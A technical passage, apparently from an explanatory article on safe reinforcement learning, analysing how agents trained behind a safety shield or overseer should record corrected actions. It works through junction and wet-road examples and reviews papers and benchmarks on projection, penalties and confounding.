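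They tested Q-learning in two grid worlds, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall. In the larger grid it also had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots collected negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, only the robot that submitted rankings of three actions and received no punishments found the best route. Robots that proposed one action per step, or were punished for blocked actions, settled on worse routes.

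The other tests used different learners. With the shield, a neural network learned more quickly to drive a simulated car around a block, and it never crashed. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance. In the water tank test, Q-learning and Sarsa both reached the best policy with or without the shield, but they reached it much sooner with it.

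These results support shielding more strongly than they support learning from the executed action. In the grid worlds, every correction produced at least two updates, one for the executed action and one for the blocked proposal. The extra updates may account for some of the faster learning, and no run updated on the executed action alone.

### What Q-learning never finds out

Q-learning can use a record of executed actions because it estimates the value of waiting as the reward for waiting plus the value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Neither part depends on whether the agent or the overseer chose to wait, provided that the overseer does not act on information missing from the state.

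When Q-learning learns from the executed action, it can't correct its estimate for an action that the overseer always blocks. The robot never crosses at the junction, so "cross" never appears in the data and its value never changes. Suppose the designer starts all three estimates high, at 10, which is a common way to make an agent try every action. The estimate for waiting falls towards 1 and the estimate for the detour falls towards 4, but "cross" stays at 10. The robot then proposes crossing whenever it follows its estimates, the overseer makes it wait, and it earns 1 when it could have earned 4. Further exploration doesn't help, because each new proposal to cross is recorded as "wait".

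A starting value of 0 avoids this only because the permitted actions earn positive rewards. If the designer lowered every reward by 5, waiting would earn −4 and the detour −1. The value of "cross" would still be 0, because it is never updated, and it would again be the highest at the junction.

The error also spreads to other states. Suppose driving up to the junction earns nothing and γ is 0.9. Q-learning's target for that move is 0.9 times the highest estimate at the junction, so the target is 9 when it should be 3.6. A robot with another route worth 5 would then drive to the junction, propose crossing and end up waiting.

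A neural network extrapolates from the actions it has data on instead of keeping a separate, unchanged entry for "cross", so its estimate for a blocked action could be too high or too low. Markgraf and colleagues note that a critic trained only on safe actions learns no meaningful values for the others. The extra update in Alshiekh and colleagues' scheme removes the problem for actions the agent proposes, since a punishment or a shared reward replaces the starting value.

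### The policy gradient at the junction

Policy-gradient methods have a more serious problem. Suppose the robot's policy stores one adjustable number per action, called a logit. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. For a policy of this kind, the gradient of log π(*a* | *s*), known as the *score*, is 1 minus the action's probability for the logit of the action itself, and minus the probability of each other action for the others. In the order cross, wait, detour, the scores at the junction are

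- cross: (0.4, −0.1, −0.3)
- wait: (−0.6, 0.9, −0.3)
- detour: (−0.6, −0.1, 0.7)

The correct gradient of the supervised return averages the reward times the score over the robot's proposals:

0.6 × 1 × (0.4, −0.1, −0.3) + 0.1 × 1 × (−0.6, 0.9, −0.3) + 0.3 × 4 × (−0.6, −0.1, 0.7) = (−0.54, −0.09, 0.63)

A small step in this direction makes crossing and waiting less attractive and the detour more attractive. If the program puts the executed action into the score instead, the 60% of visits that began with a proposal to cross count as waiting:

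0.7 × 1 × (−0.6, 0.9, −0.3) + 0.3 × 4 × (−0.6, −0.1, 0.7) = (−1.14, 0.51, 0.63)

The logit of "wait" now rises, although waiting earns less than the average reward of 1.9. The policy chooses "wait" in only one visit out of ten, but the program multiplies the score of "wait" by its reward in seven out of ten, because it treats the overseer's corrections as the policy's own choices.

With the robot's average return of 1.9 as the baseline, the executed-action update becomes

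0.7 × (−0.9) × (−0.6, 0.9, −0.3) + 0.3 × 2.1 × (−0.6, −0.1, 0.7) = (0, −0.63, 0.63)

The logit of "cross" no longer changes, and all the poor results count against "wait". The probability of crossing still falls because the logit of the detour rises, but at first it falls only about a third as fast as under the correct gradient.

### Why the baseline changes the answer

A baseline is supposed to reduce the noise in the gradient without changing its average. Ciosek and Whiteson (2018), in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if the actions come from the policy, the average score is zero, since raising some probabilities must lower others by the same total. Multiplying the scores by a constant baseline therefore adds nothing on average. They also point out that the standard estimator assumes the action in the score is the one the agent executed.

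At the junction, the average score of the proposed actions is indeed (0, 0, 0). The average score of the executed actions is

0.7 × (−0.6, 0.9, −0.3) + 0.3 × (−0.6, −0.1, 0.7) = (−0.6, 0.6, 0)

These are the frequencies of the executed actions, (0, 0.7, 0.3), minus the policy's probabilities, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Subtracting a baseline *b* from the rewards subtracts *b* times this vector from the expected gradient. With a baseline of 1.9, the expected gradient changes by (1.14, −1.14, 0), which is the difference between the two executed-action results.

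In a one-step task, adding a constant to every reward can also reverse the executed-action update, even though it cannot change which policy is best.

| Update at the junction | Cross | Wait | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, any baseline | −0.54 | −0.09 | 0.63 |
| Executed action, no baseline | −1.14 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Executed action, baseline of 1.9 | 0 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| Executed action, no baseline, every reward lowered by 5 | 1.86 | −2.49 | 0.63 |

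In the last row, the robot becomes more likely to propose crossing, and a small step along the expected gradient reduces its average return even with the overseer present. If the robot keeps following this gradient, it ends up proposing to cross every time. The detour's entry never changes because the overseer never blocks the detour or substitutes it for another action.

The vector (−0.6, 0.6, 0) is also the direction the policy would move if it copied the executed actions. Without a baseline, the executed-action update therefore partly trains the robot to imitate the overseer when rewards are positive, and to do the opposite of what the overseer did when they are negative. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, make the same separation for language models that learn from another policy's outputs. Lowering the baseline by a constant adds a term that trains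 the model to imitate that policy.

PPO does not remove the bias, because its probability ratio compares the agent's current policy with the agent's policy at the time of data collection. If an engineer stores "wait" as the action, both probabilities are the agent's own probabilities of waiting, and neither includes the overseer's influence. The ratio starts at 1 in each round of updates, so with a baseline of 1.9 the first expected step is again (0, −0.63, 0.63).

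### Importance weights

The standard way to learn from another policy's actions is to reweight them. If μ(*a* | *s*) is the probability with which an action appears in the data, the program multiplies each entry by the *importance weight*

π(*a* | *s*) / μ(*a* | *s*)

Actions that appear too often in the data are given less weight, and actions that appear too rarely are given more. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the condition for an unbiased result, called the *support condition*, which requires the data source to give a positive probability to every action that the policy might take.

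An overseer that always blocks crossing violates this condition. The data contain "wait" with probability 0.7 and the detour with probability 0.3, so the weights are 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, for waiting and 1 for the detour. Crossing has probability 0 in the data, and multiplying by any weight leaves it at 0. The weighted average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.3.

That number is an attempt to estimate the robot's return *without* the overseer, which is −10.7. The missing 12 points are the 0.6 × 20 that the robot would lose by crossing. The weighted gradient has the same gap:

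0.1 × 1 × (−0.6, 0.9, −0.3) + 0.3 × 4 × (−0.6, −0.1, 0.7) = (−0.78, −0.03, 0.81)

Without the overseer, the true gradient is (−5.58, 1.17, 4.41). The weighted version points away from crossing, but much too weakly, because leaving out the crossings amounts to assuming they would have earned 0. With a baseline, leaving them out amounts to assuming they would have earned the baseline, so a baseline of 10 would push the robot towards crossing, much as a starting value of 10 did in Q-learning.

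Even with full support, importance weights estimate the reward the policy would earn without the overseer, which is the wrong target if the overseer will stay. If a human overseer sometimes lets a crossing through, the support condition holds, but the program still needs the probability of each executed action, including the overseer's choices. A log of proposals and corrections provides these probabilities only if somebody fits a model of the overseer to the log.

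Variance is a further problem in long tasks. The weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights of its steps, so if the policy is twice as likely as the data source to take each of 20 recorded actions, the weight is about a million. Cao and colleagues write that the variance typically grows exponentially with the number of steps, and consider these weights impractical for training language models. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), modern variants cap or normalise the weights, which adds some bias but makes learning more stable.

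Capping also brings back the baseline problem. With complete weights and full support, the baseline again cancels out of the average. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that capping the weights leaves a term proportional to both the baseline and the amount cut off. A positive baseline then pushes the policy to become more deterministic, and a negative one discourages it from raising the weights above the cap.

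### Counting every proposal that leads to the same action

The bias at the junction arises because the program uses the probability that the robot *chooses* to wait, which is 0.1. If the overseer stays, the relevant probability is that the robot *ends up* waiting, which is 0.7. This is the sum of the probabilities of all proposals that lead to "wait".

The gradient of log(0.6 + 0.1) with respect to the three logits is approximately (0.257, 0.043, −0.3). The logit of "cross" now gets a positive share, because raising it makes waiting more likely. The logit of "wait" gets a smaller share in proportion to its smaller probability. With this score for waiting and the usual one for the detour, the expected gradient is

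0.7 × 1 × (0.257, 0.043, −0.3) + 0.3 × 4 × (−0.6, −0.1, 0.7) = (−0.54, −0.09, 0.63)

This is the correct gradient, and adding a constant baseline doesn't change it, because the actions in the data are now drawn from the same probabilities used in the score.

Fujita and Maeda (2018) developed the idea in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* for motors and other devices that accept only a limited range of commands. The environment clips any command outside the range, but programmers commonly calculate the gradient from the proposed action, as if no clipping had happened. Fujita and Maeda show that this gradient estimate is unbiased but noisier than necessary. For a clipped command, they replace the probability density of the exact proposal with the total probability of all proposals beyond the same limit.

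If the speed limit is 2 metres per second and the agent draws proposals from a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, proposals of 3 and 5 both produce a speed of 2, but their scores with respect to the mean are 1 and 3. The same outcome therefore produces updates of different sizes. The clipped gradient gives both proposals a score of about 0.8, the average score of all proposals above the limit. If the program instead scored the executed speed of 2 under the original bell curve, the score would be 0, so a clipped step could never move the mean, however good or bad its result.

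Fujita and Maeda prove that their estimator has the same average as the conventional one and that its variance is never higher. When an action has several components, their proof requires the policy to draw each component independently. On simulated control benchmarks, their estimator generally performed better than the conventional one.

They also cover rewards that depend on the original proposal, such as a penalty for exceeding the limit. Proposals of 3 and 5 then earn different rewards, so the program can't treat them as equivalent. They therefore split the return. The immediate reward keeps the score of the exact proposal, while the later rewards, which depend only on the clipped command, use the total probability. A designer could apply the same split to a penalised record.

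In *Marginal Policy Gradients*, Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018) extend the method from clipping to any fixed transformation of the action and drop the requirement of independent components. Earlier implementations for clipped actions updated either on the unclipped action, which gives unnecessarily high variance, or on the clipped one, which makes the learning off-policy. Their estimator uses the probability distribution of the transformed actions. They prove that it is unbiased and that its variance is lower than when updating on the untransformed action, by an amount that measures how much information about the proposed action the transformation removes.

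At the junction, the marginal update has moderately lower variance than the proposed-action update. With a baseline of 1.9, the variance of a single update, summed over the three logits, is 0.53 for the marginal update and 0.67 for the proposed-action one. The reduction comes entirely from treating the two ways of ending up at the kerb alike.

Eisenach and colleagues tested a setting in which the policy proposes a point in the plane and the environment uses only the direction from the origin to that point. In a task where an agent had to cross a platform without falling off, the marginal estimator had roughly half the variance of the standard one, both before training and after convergence. Only the agent trained with the marginal estimator reached the maximum possible reward. In one-on-one matches of the video game *King of Glory*, an agent trained with the marginal estimator also beat the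 built-in computer opponent more often than one trained with the standard estimator.

Both methods require identifying which proposals lead to each executed action and adding up their probabilities. This is easy for a clipped speed or a table of three actions, but much harder for a projection onto a complicated set in many dimensions. With a human supervisor, there is no formula for which proposals lead to which executed action.

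### Scoring the proposal and valuing the result

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, avoid the sum by using both actions in one update:

E [ ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) *A*(*s*, *ã*) ]

The program combines the score of the proposed action *a* with the advantage *A* of the executed action *ã*. When the junction robot proposes crossing but has to wait, the program uses the score of "cross", (0.4, −0.1, −0.3), and the advantage of waiting, −0.9. The average over all proposals is again (−0.54, −0.09, 0.63).

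At the junction, this works because a proposal has exactly the same value as the action it turns into. Projection needs a longer argument because the executed action has no ordinary probability density on the boundary. Gros and colleagues first replace the projection with a smooth approximation that maps nearby proposals to different executed actions. A change of variables then gives the density of the executed action from the density of the proposal. The correction factor doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient of the log density, leaving the score of the proposal. Finally, they let the approximation approach the true projection.

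The argument requires an overseer whose rule does not contain the policy's parameters. Gros and colleagues also consider an overseer that plans several steps ahead, for which the result holds only if the planner's objective does not depend on those parameters. An overseer that predicted the agent's next moves from its current policy could violate this condition, because changing the policy would also change the corrections. Their simulation applies the method to a small linear system with a planning overseer. It illustrates the method but doesn't measure its benefit, because it includes no uncorrected learner for comparison.

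With this split, the critic can learn from the record of executed actions, which accurately describes what happened. The actor uses the probabilities of its own proposals, which keeps the update on-policy. The critic also never needs a value for crossing, because the program looks up the value of waiting instead.

Ciosek and Whiteson's alternative, the expected policy gradient, shows why that matters. It updates the actor by summing the score times the critic's estimate over every action, weighted by the policy's probabilities, instead of using the sampled action. A correction can no longer put the wrong action into the score, but the sum still includes the critic's estimate for "cross". If the critic has learned only from executed actions and that estimate is still 0, the result is (−0.78, −0.03, 0.81), the same flawed gradient that importance weighting produced. If the critic has learned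 from proposals, the estimate is 1 and the gradient is correct.

*FAITH* splits its data in a similar way. Only the task policy learns from fresh runs. The safety critic, a backup controller and the filter itself learn off-policy from stored older transitions. These include unsafe and borderline cases, so the three components retain what they learned about danger as the task policy changes.

Deterministic policies have no score function, so Gros and colleagues recommend multiplying the gradient by the projection's Jacobian. Leaving it out generally biases the gradient.

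An unbiased gradient can still be useless. In the earlier example with a proposed speed of 5, a limit of 2 and a best speed of 1.5, the correct gradient is zero. Leaving out the matrix biases the update but works better here, because the update then follows the critic's slope at 2. That slope points towards lower speeds, so the proposal eventually reaches 1.5. A fixed fallback action gives even less information than a projection, because it does not vary with the proposal in any direction. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) identifies this as a reason agents behind a hard filter get little guidance on how to avoid the next intervention.

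### Projecting a policy learned by Q-learning

Gros and colleagues also examine a common arrangement for Q-learning. The learner estimates values from executed actions and picks the action with the highest estimate, then the overseer projects that choice onto the permitted set. They show that the projected action may not be the best permitted one, even if the estimates are exact for every permitted action.

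For example, suppose the robot chooses a speed *x* and a steering angle *y*, and the value of the pair is

*Q*(*x*, *y*) = −[(*x* − 3)² + (*x* − 3)*y* + *y*²]

The highest value is 0, at a speed of 3 and an angle of 0. With a speed limit of 2, projection reduces the speed and keeps the angle, which gives (2, 0) and a value of −1. The best permitted pair is (2, 0.5), with a value of −0.75. The robot should also steer differently at the lower speed, but projection picks the nearest permitted pair regardless of its value.

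The loss arises because the learner estimates values for executed actions but chooses among all actions. A learner that estimated values for proposed actions would learn that proposing (3, 0) earns −1 and proposing (2, 0.5) earns −0.75, and would switch to proposing (2, 0.5).

The remedy that Gros and colleagues propose is to build the limit into the choice. Their paper minimises costs, so in terms of rewards the rule is to execute

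the permitted action *â* with the highest *Q*(*s*, *â*)

If the estimates are correct for all permitted actions, this gives the best safe policy. Estimates for forbidden actions no longer matter, however wrong they are. At the junction, the robot compares 1 for waiting with 4 for the detour and ignores the 10 under "cross".

The maximum over next actions in the Q-learning update must also be restricted to permitted actions. The move towards the junction then gets its correct value of 3.6. Sarsa doesn't need this change, because under this rule every next action in its data is already permitted.

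Because the method chooses only among permitted actions, it is a form of masking for Q-learning. The agent therefore again needs the permitted set, or at least the formulas that define it, before it acts.

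## Experiments comparing what the learner records

The arithmetic at the junction leads to two predictions. An on-policy algorithm should do badly with the executed-action record. A learner behind a projecting overseer should do badly with the proposed-action record, unless a penalty breaks the ties between aliased actions. The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues is relevant to both predictions because it runs several algorithms on every combination of the four records with replacement and projection.

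### Two balancing tasks and five algorithms

In the easier task, the agent holds a pendulum upright. The state is the pendulum's angle and rotation speed, and the action is a single number. In the harder task, a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. Its state has six components and its action has two.

Before training, Krasowski and colleagues computed a safe set like the one in Oh and colleagues' theorem, allowing for any disturbance within known bounds. Every method used this set, so none had a stricter overseer than the others. Under replacement, the overseer drew a safe action at random. Krasowski and colleagues also tried a failsafe controller as the substitute, but only with the proposed-action and penalised records, because the controller's output might not be among the actions available to a discrete agent.

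Three of the algorithms were off-policy: TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. The other two were versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a finite list of actions. The researchers trained each combination ten times, with 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. They measured the reward, excluding any penalty, and the intervention rate, which is the share of steps in which the overseer changed the action.

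In the quadrotor training curves, averaged over the five algorithms, the penalised record had the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection. The executed-action and double records did better than the proposed-action record under projection but worse under replacement.

The appendix also gives results for the trained agents in 30 test episodes. Each cell below shows the mean reward on the quadrotor (closer to zero is better) and the intervention rate. "Replacement" here means random replacement.

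| Algorithm and alteration | Proposed-action | Penalised | Executed-action | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO continuous, projection | −0.31, 47% | −0.33, 44% | −0.44, 68% | −0.39, 57% |
| PPO continuous, replacement | −0.39, 23% | −0.28, 10% | −0.43, 86% | −0.36, 41% |
| PPO discrete, projection | −0.34, 46% | −0.24, 2% | −0.44, 74% | −0.35, 16% |
| PPO discrete, replacement | −0.13, 2% | −0.11, 0% | −0.42, 82% | −0.38, 32% |
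| TD3, projection | −0.25, 26% | −0.22, 26% | −0.21, 28% | −0.21, 28% |
| TD3, replacement | −0.19, 12% | −0.21, 13% | −0.18, 7% | −0.21, 6% |
| SAC, projection | −0.20, 52% | −0.19, 49% | −0.19, 49% | −0.20, 49% |
| SAC, replacement | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.16, 5% |
| DQN, projection | −0.09, 12% | −0.05, 0% | −0.06, 0% | −0.05, 0% |
| DQN, replacement | −0.05, 0% | −0.06, 0% | −0.07, 1% | −0.07, 0% |

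These results only partly agree with the training curves. The penalised record still has the best average under both alterations, at −0.21 with projection and −0.16 with replacement. But under projection the executed-action record now averages −0.27, worse than the proposed-action record's −0.24. Recording the executed action helped the three off-policy algorithms slightly and hurt both versions of PPO.

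For the off-policy algorithms, the choice of record made little difference. With projection, the penalised, executed-action and double records all averaged −0.15, compared with −0.18 for the proposed-action record. With replacement, all four records scored between −0.13 and −0.15, and the penalty did not improve results. The ranking of the records therefore mostly reflects the PPO results.

### Mismatch, aliasing and what the benchmark tested

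PPO did worst with the executed-action record in all four of its rows, and the overseer corrected the trained agents in 68% to 86% of steps. This fits the on-policy bias derived earlier. The double record's results fit it too, since its reward and intervention rate lie between those of the penalised and executed-action records in every PPO row.

Krasowski and colleagues plotted PPO, an on-policy algorithm, separately and found that the harm was prominent there. They also suggested that it should be worse under replacement because a random substitute usually differs more from the proposal than a projected one does, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the substitute. They did not test this possible explanation.

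The pendulum results count against the idea that larger alterations to the action do more damage. Nearly every combination ended with a reward between −0.06 and −0.15. The two clear exceptions both used PPO with projection and recorded the executed action. The continuous version scored −1.14, with interventions in 76% of steps, and the discrete version scored −0.52, with interventions in 28%. With the same record, random replacement, which alters the action more, gave −0.13 and −0.09. The spread in the two exceptions was large, however.

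Aliasing could explain the other main result, that agents recording the proposed action did poorly under projection. Averaged over the five algorithms in the table, they needed correction in 37% of steps with projection and 8% with random replacement. The benchmark appeared before Markgraf and colleagues analysed aliasing under projection, and Krasowski and colleagues mention a different difficulty, which is that projection leaves the system near the edge of the safe set, so very few permitted actions remain after a few unsafe proposals in a row. Their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

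The runs with the failsafe controller give a better indication. That controller's action, like any fixed substitute, may leave the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. With the proposed-action record, discrete PPO needed correction in 41% of steps when the failsafe controller supplied the substitute, but in only 2% when the substitute was random. Adding a penalty reduced the 41% to 1%. The penalty also reduced interventions from 27% to 8% for continuous PPO and from 17% to 4% for SAC, although TD3 stayed at 5%. Aliasing would produce this pattern, but these runs weren't designed to test for it.

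Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalised record where possible, and the executed-action record only with off-policy algorithms. They used a constant penalty and warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning. A penalty could fail altogether if the agent finds a way to score well without doing the task, or learns to be safe but ignores the task.

### How large the penalty should be

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig varied the size of the penalty. Their overseer was a model predictive safety filter, which simulates the next 20 steps and makes the smallest change to the motor commands that still leaves a safe route. A PPO agent had to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure of eight. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so an agent that followed the path perfectly would have gone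 outside it.

The experiments tested three changes to ordinary training in every combination, with five training runs per combination. The changes were letting the filter correct actions during training, adding a reward penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, and starting episodes only from states that the filter had certified as safe. When the filter was active, the learner stored the proposed action. Using all three changes together gave the best return. Penalising corrections also made the flight smoother, though the benefit depended on the penalty's weight.

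They then kept all three changes and varied the weight. The highest possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the first three weights gave nearly indistinguishable results, given standard deviations of about 14. With the filter off, agents trained with the two smaller weights could hardly fly the course. A weight of 10 removed this dependence on the filter on average, but the results without it had a standard deviation of 50. Every agent broke some constraints without the filter, so even the largest weight did not make it unnecessary.

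Agents trained without any of the three changes reached 200.2 when the filter was added after training, or 210.3 with the best penalty for breaking constraints. Training with the filter gave only a modest gain over training with a well-chosen penalty. The filter made a much larger difference during training, when unfiltered agents broke constraints in 83% of steps, or 67% with the best penalty, and filtered agents did so in about 0.2%. The filter's calculations made each training step roughly five times slower.

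The trained agents also flew a real Crazyflie, five times for each setting. They had learned only in a simulator, so these flights test whether the trained behaviour transfers to hardware. With weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, the filtered agents scored 314.2, 316.1 and 305.5 out of a possible 375. An agent trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5, but one penalised for breaking constraints scored 311.7. None of these experiments trained an agent on the executed action, so they support the penalised record but do not show whether it works better than recording the executed action.

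Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a much narrower range of usable penalties. A simulated robot had to reach the correct button among moving obstacles, and a failsafe controller stopped it when its plan became unsafe. With a penalty of 0.01 per intervention, the PPO agent relied on the controller as much as before. With a penalty of 0.1, it avoided interventions above all else, and its task performance collapsed.

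They therefore changed the overseer's method. Each of the agent's decisions lasts several control steps, and the failsafe controller can interrupt at any of them. Before a decision takes effect, their program checks whether the whole movement, followed by a stop, would avoid every position an obstacle could reach. If it wouldn't, *proactive replacement* draws random actions until one passes the check, and *proactive projection* looks for a safe target near the intended one. If neither finds a safe alternative, the robot performs a neutral action. The failsafe controller remains as a backup.

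In four navigation tasks with ten training runs each, proactive projection greatly reduced the number of failsafe stops but slightly lowered return. Proactive replacement helped less because it often found no safe action. In a simulated task where a robot arm worked near a person, the failsafe controller intervened in 2.5% of steps without either method. Both methods reduced this to about 0.25%, with no loss of performance for replacement and a slight loss for projection. The researchers also ran the trained agents on a real six-joint arm, where the motion became smoother.

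The reduction applies only to failsafe stops. A proactive alteration is also a correction, so the agent may still be proposing unsafe movements that the program now replaces earlier. Thumm and colleagues compared ways of correcting the agent, so their results can't be used to rank the records. The results still show how sensitive the best-ranked record can be to the size of its penalty.

### Comparisons from 2026

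Dhruv Singh Kushwaha and Zoleikha Abdollahi Biron tested aliasing more directly in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC behind a projecting filter five times on each of two versions of CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

With the proposed-action record and no penalty, four of the ten runs never learned. Their final returns were between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. Kushwaha and Biron examined the critics to see how they differed. In a failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single executed action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

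A penalty on the squared correction with a weight of 0.3 rescued all four runs, while a weight of 1 rescued one of them only partly. These results are stronger evidence for the aliasing explanation than the benchmark is, because the researchers measured both the flat critic and its effect on learning. They also show that aliasing can stop learning completely in the arrangement that Markgraf and colleagues found the more robust of their two.

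Kushwaha and Biron also kept the penalty but trained the critic on executed actions, and one of the ten runs stalled. That critic had never trained on the proposals that the filter changed. The difference between one failure in ten and none in ten is too small to rank the methods. Training was clearly slower, by a factor of about six, because this version had to solve the filter's optimisation problem for every target action.

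Other recent work disagrees with the ranking but does not test the alternatives head to head. Bista's textbook advises training the critic on the executed action, because the value function would otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never took effect. This advice does not affect PPO, whose critic estimates only the value of a state. The damage in the benchmark came from using the executed action in the policy update. The disagreement therefore concerns critics that estimate action values, for which the benchmark found only small differences. *FAITH* departs from the ranking by omitting the penalty, so that no safety term competes with the return. It relies on training through the filter to adapt the policy to interventions.

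### How far the ranking carries over

The benchmark's two tasks are small, with at most six state variables and two action components. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to transfer because engineers often describe a complex machine with a simple model plus a disturbance term. But their safety check relies on a description of the safe set that takes too much computation for larger systems, so repeating the comparison on a robot with many joints would require changing the overseer. The experiments also didn't test dropping the corrected steps from the agent's training data, which is another of the designer's options.

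A larger limitation is that the benchmark's overseer never lets an unsafe action through. It may reject some safe ones, but only by a fixed rule. The penalised record depends on this reliability because it counts every correction against the proposed action. Suppose the overseer at the junction blocks half of the proposed detours by mistake. Without a penalty, proposing the detour is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which is still the best choice. With a penalty of 5, this falls to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0, so the robot learns to wait and earns 1. A Q-learning robot with the executed-action record would still value the detour at 4, because it would store the wrongly blocked attempts under "wait".

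## When the overseer knows something the agent does not

The overseer at the junction had no information that the robot lacked. It blocked crossing every time, so its corrections depended only on the state and the proposal. Other overseers know more than the agent. A supervisor may see ice that the robot's camera misses, and a doctor who overrides an algorithm's recommendation may have noticed something about the patient that isn't in the file. A fact that the agent can't observe then affects both which action is executed and how well it turns out. Statisticians call such a fact a *confounder*. It violates the condition under which Q-learning could use executed actions, which was that the overseer does not act on information missing from the state.

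### The wet road

Suppose a robot can drive fast or slow. The road is wet on half of its trips, at random, and only the overseer can see this. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −20 on a wet one, while driving slow earns 5 on a dry road and 2 on a wet one. The overseer changes "fast" to "slow" on wet roads and leaves all other proposals unchanged. The robot proposes each speed half the time, so the four combinations of proposed speed and road condition are equally common.

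| Road | Proposed | Executed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | fast | fast | 10 |
| Wet | fast | slow | 2 |
| Dry | slow | slow | 5 |
| Wet | slow | slow | 2 |

The executed-action record has only the reward of 10 under "fast". Under "slow" it has three kinds of trip, whose rewards average (2 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 3. The proposed-action record gives (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 for "fast" and (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 for "slow". These are the correct values of the two proposals while the overseer stays. Without the overseer, driving fast would be worth (10 − 20) / 2 = −5 and driving slow would still be worth 3.5.

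The executed-action record makes driving fast look better than it is because the robot drove fast only on dry roads. It makes driving slow look worse than it is because the overseer's corrections add wet-road trips to the slow ones, so two thirds of the slow trips were on wet roads. This second error grows as the robot learns. If the robot ends up proposing "fast" nearly every time, almost all its slow trips are on wet roads and the estimate for "slow" falls towards 2.

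Here the errors do no harm under supervision, because "fast" has the higher value in both records. But suppose driving fast earned only 4 on a dry road. Driving slow would then be better in any weather. The proposed-action record would reflect this, with 3 for "fast" and 3.5 for "slow", but the executed-action record would have 4 for "fast" and 3 for "slow". A robot learning from the executed-action record would keep proposing "fast", and more data wouldn't help, because the estimate for "slow" can never rise above 3.5.

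With the original rewards, dropping the corrected steps gives 10 for "fast" and 3.5 for "slow", so it removes only one of the two errors. A penalty of 5 per correction lowers the value of proposing "fast" from 6 to 3.5, the same as "slow". With any larger penalty, the robot would drive slow on every trip. It would earn 3.5 instead of the 6 it could earn by letting the overseer decide when to slow down, but it would be safe to leave unsupervised. The −5 never appears in the records because nobody drove fast on a wet road, and importance weights can't make up for the missing trips.

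The proposed-action record is reliable here because the weather is drawn separately for each trip. On a longer drive, a road that is wet now will probably be wet at the next step too. The consequences of a proposal then depend on more than the state the robot observes, so the theorem on filtered decision processes no longer applies.

### Treatment assigned and treatment taken

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients in a trial don't take their assigned treatment. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares patients by assigned treatment, which corresponds to recording the proposed action. An *as-treated* analysis compares them by the treatment they took, which corresponds to recording the executed action. A *per-protocol* analysis excludes patients who departed from their assignment, which corresponds to dropping the corrected steps.

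Researchers usually prefer the first of these because they assign treatments at random. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that random assignment leaves no confounding between the assigned treatment and the outcome, and that excluding participants can reintroduce confounding. An as-treated analysis has a similar weakness because, according to *Statistical Methods for Adjusting Estimates of Treatment Effectiveness for Patient Nonadherence*, the people who received a treatment are unlikely to be comparable to those who did not.

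The Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack, provides a well-known example. In 1980, researchers found that men who took their placebo reliably lived longer than men who did not. The pills had no active ingredient, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. Adjusting for several known risk factors did not remove the gap, and some researchers concluded that only intention-to-treat analyses could be trusted.

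In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) challenge that conclusion. Their earlier reanalysis had reduced the difference in five-year survival from 10.9 to 2.5 percentage points. The newer one, of 2,787 men in the placebo group, also accounted for the timing of deaths. It adjusted for 39 characteristics at the start of the trial and for changes in health and habits at later visits. The main estimate of the difference was 0.01 percentage points, and other models gave estimates from −0.7 to 4.5. These results suggest that measured reasons for taking the pills explain much of the original gap. They don't prove that the groups were equally healthy after adjustment, because the confidence interval for the main estimate ran from −12.2 to 13.2.

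An engineer could make the same kind of adjustment for an overseer by logging the facts behind each correction. In the wet-road example, if the log included the weather, the learner could estimate the value of each executed action separately for wet and dry roads, but it would still have no data on driving fast on wet roads.

### Bandits with noncompliance

The simplest learning problem with this structure is a *bandit*, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions, receives a reward and starts afresh. Researchers measure a bandit algorithm by its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always making the best choice. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. Linear regret means the learner keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

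Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, study learners that recommend a treatment and then find out which one the patient took. They define three protocols for crediting the reward.

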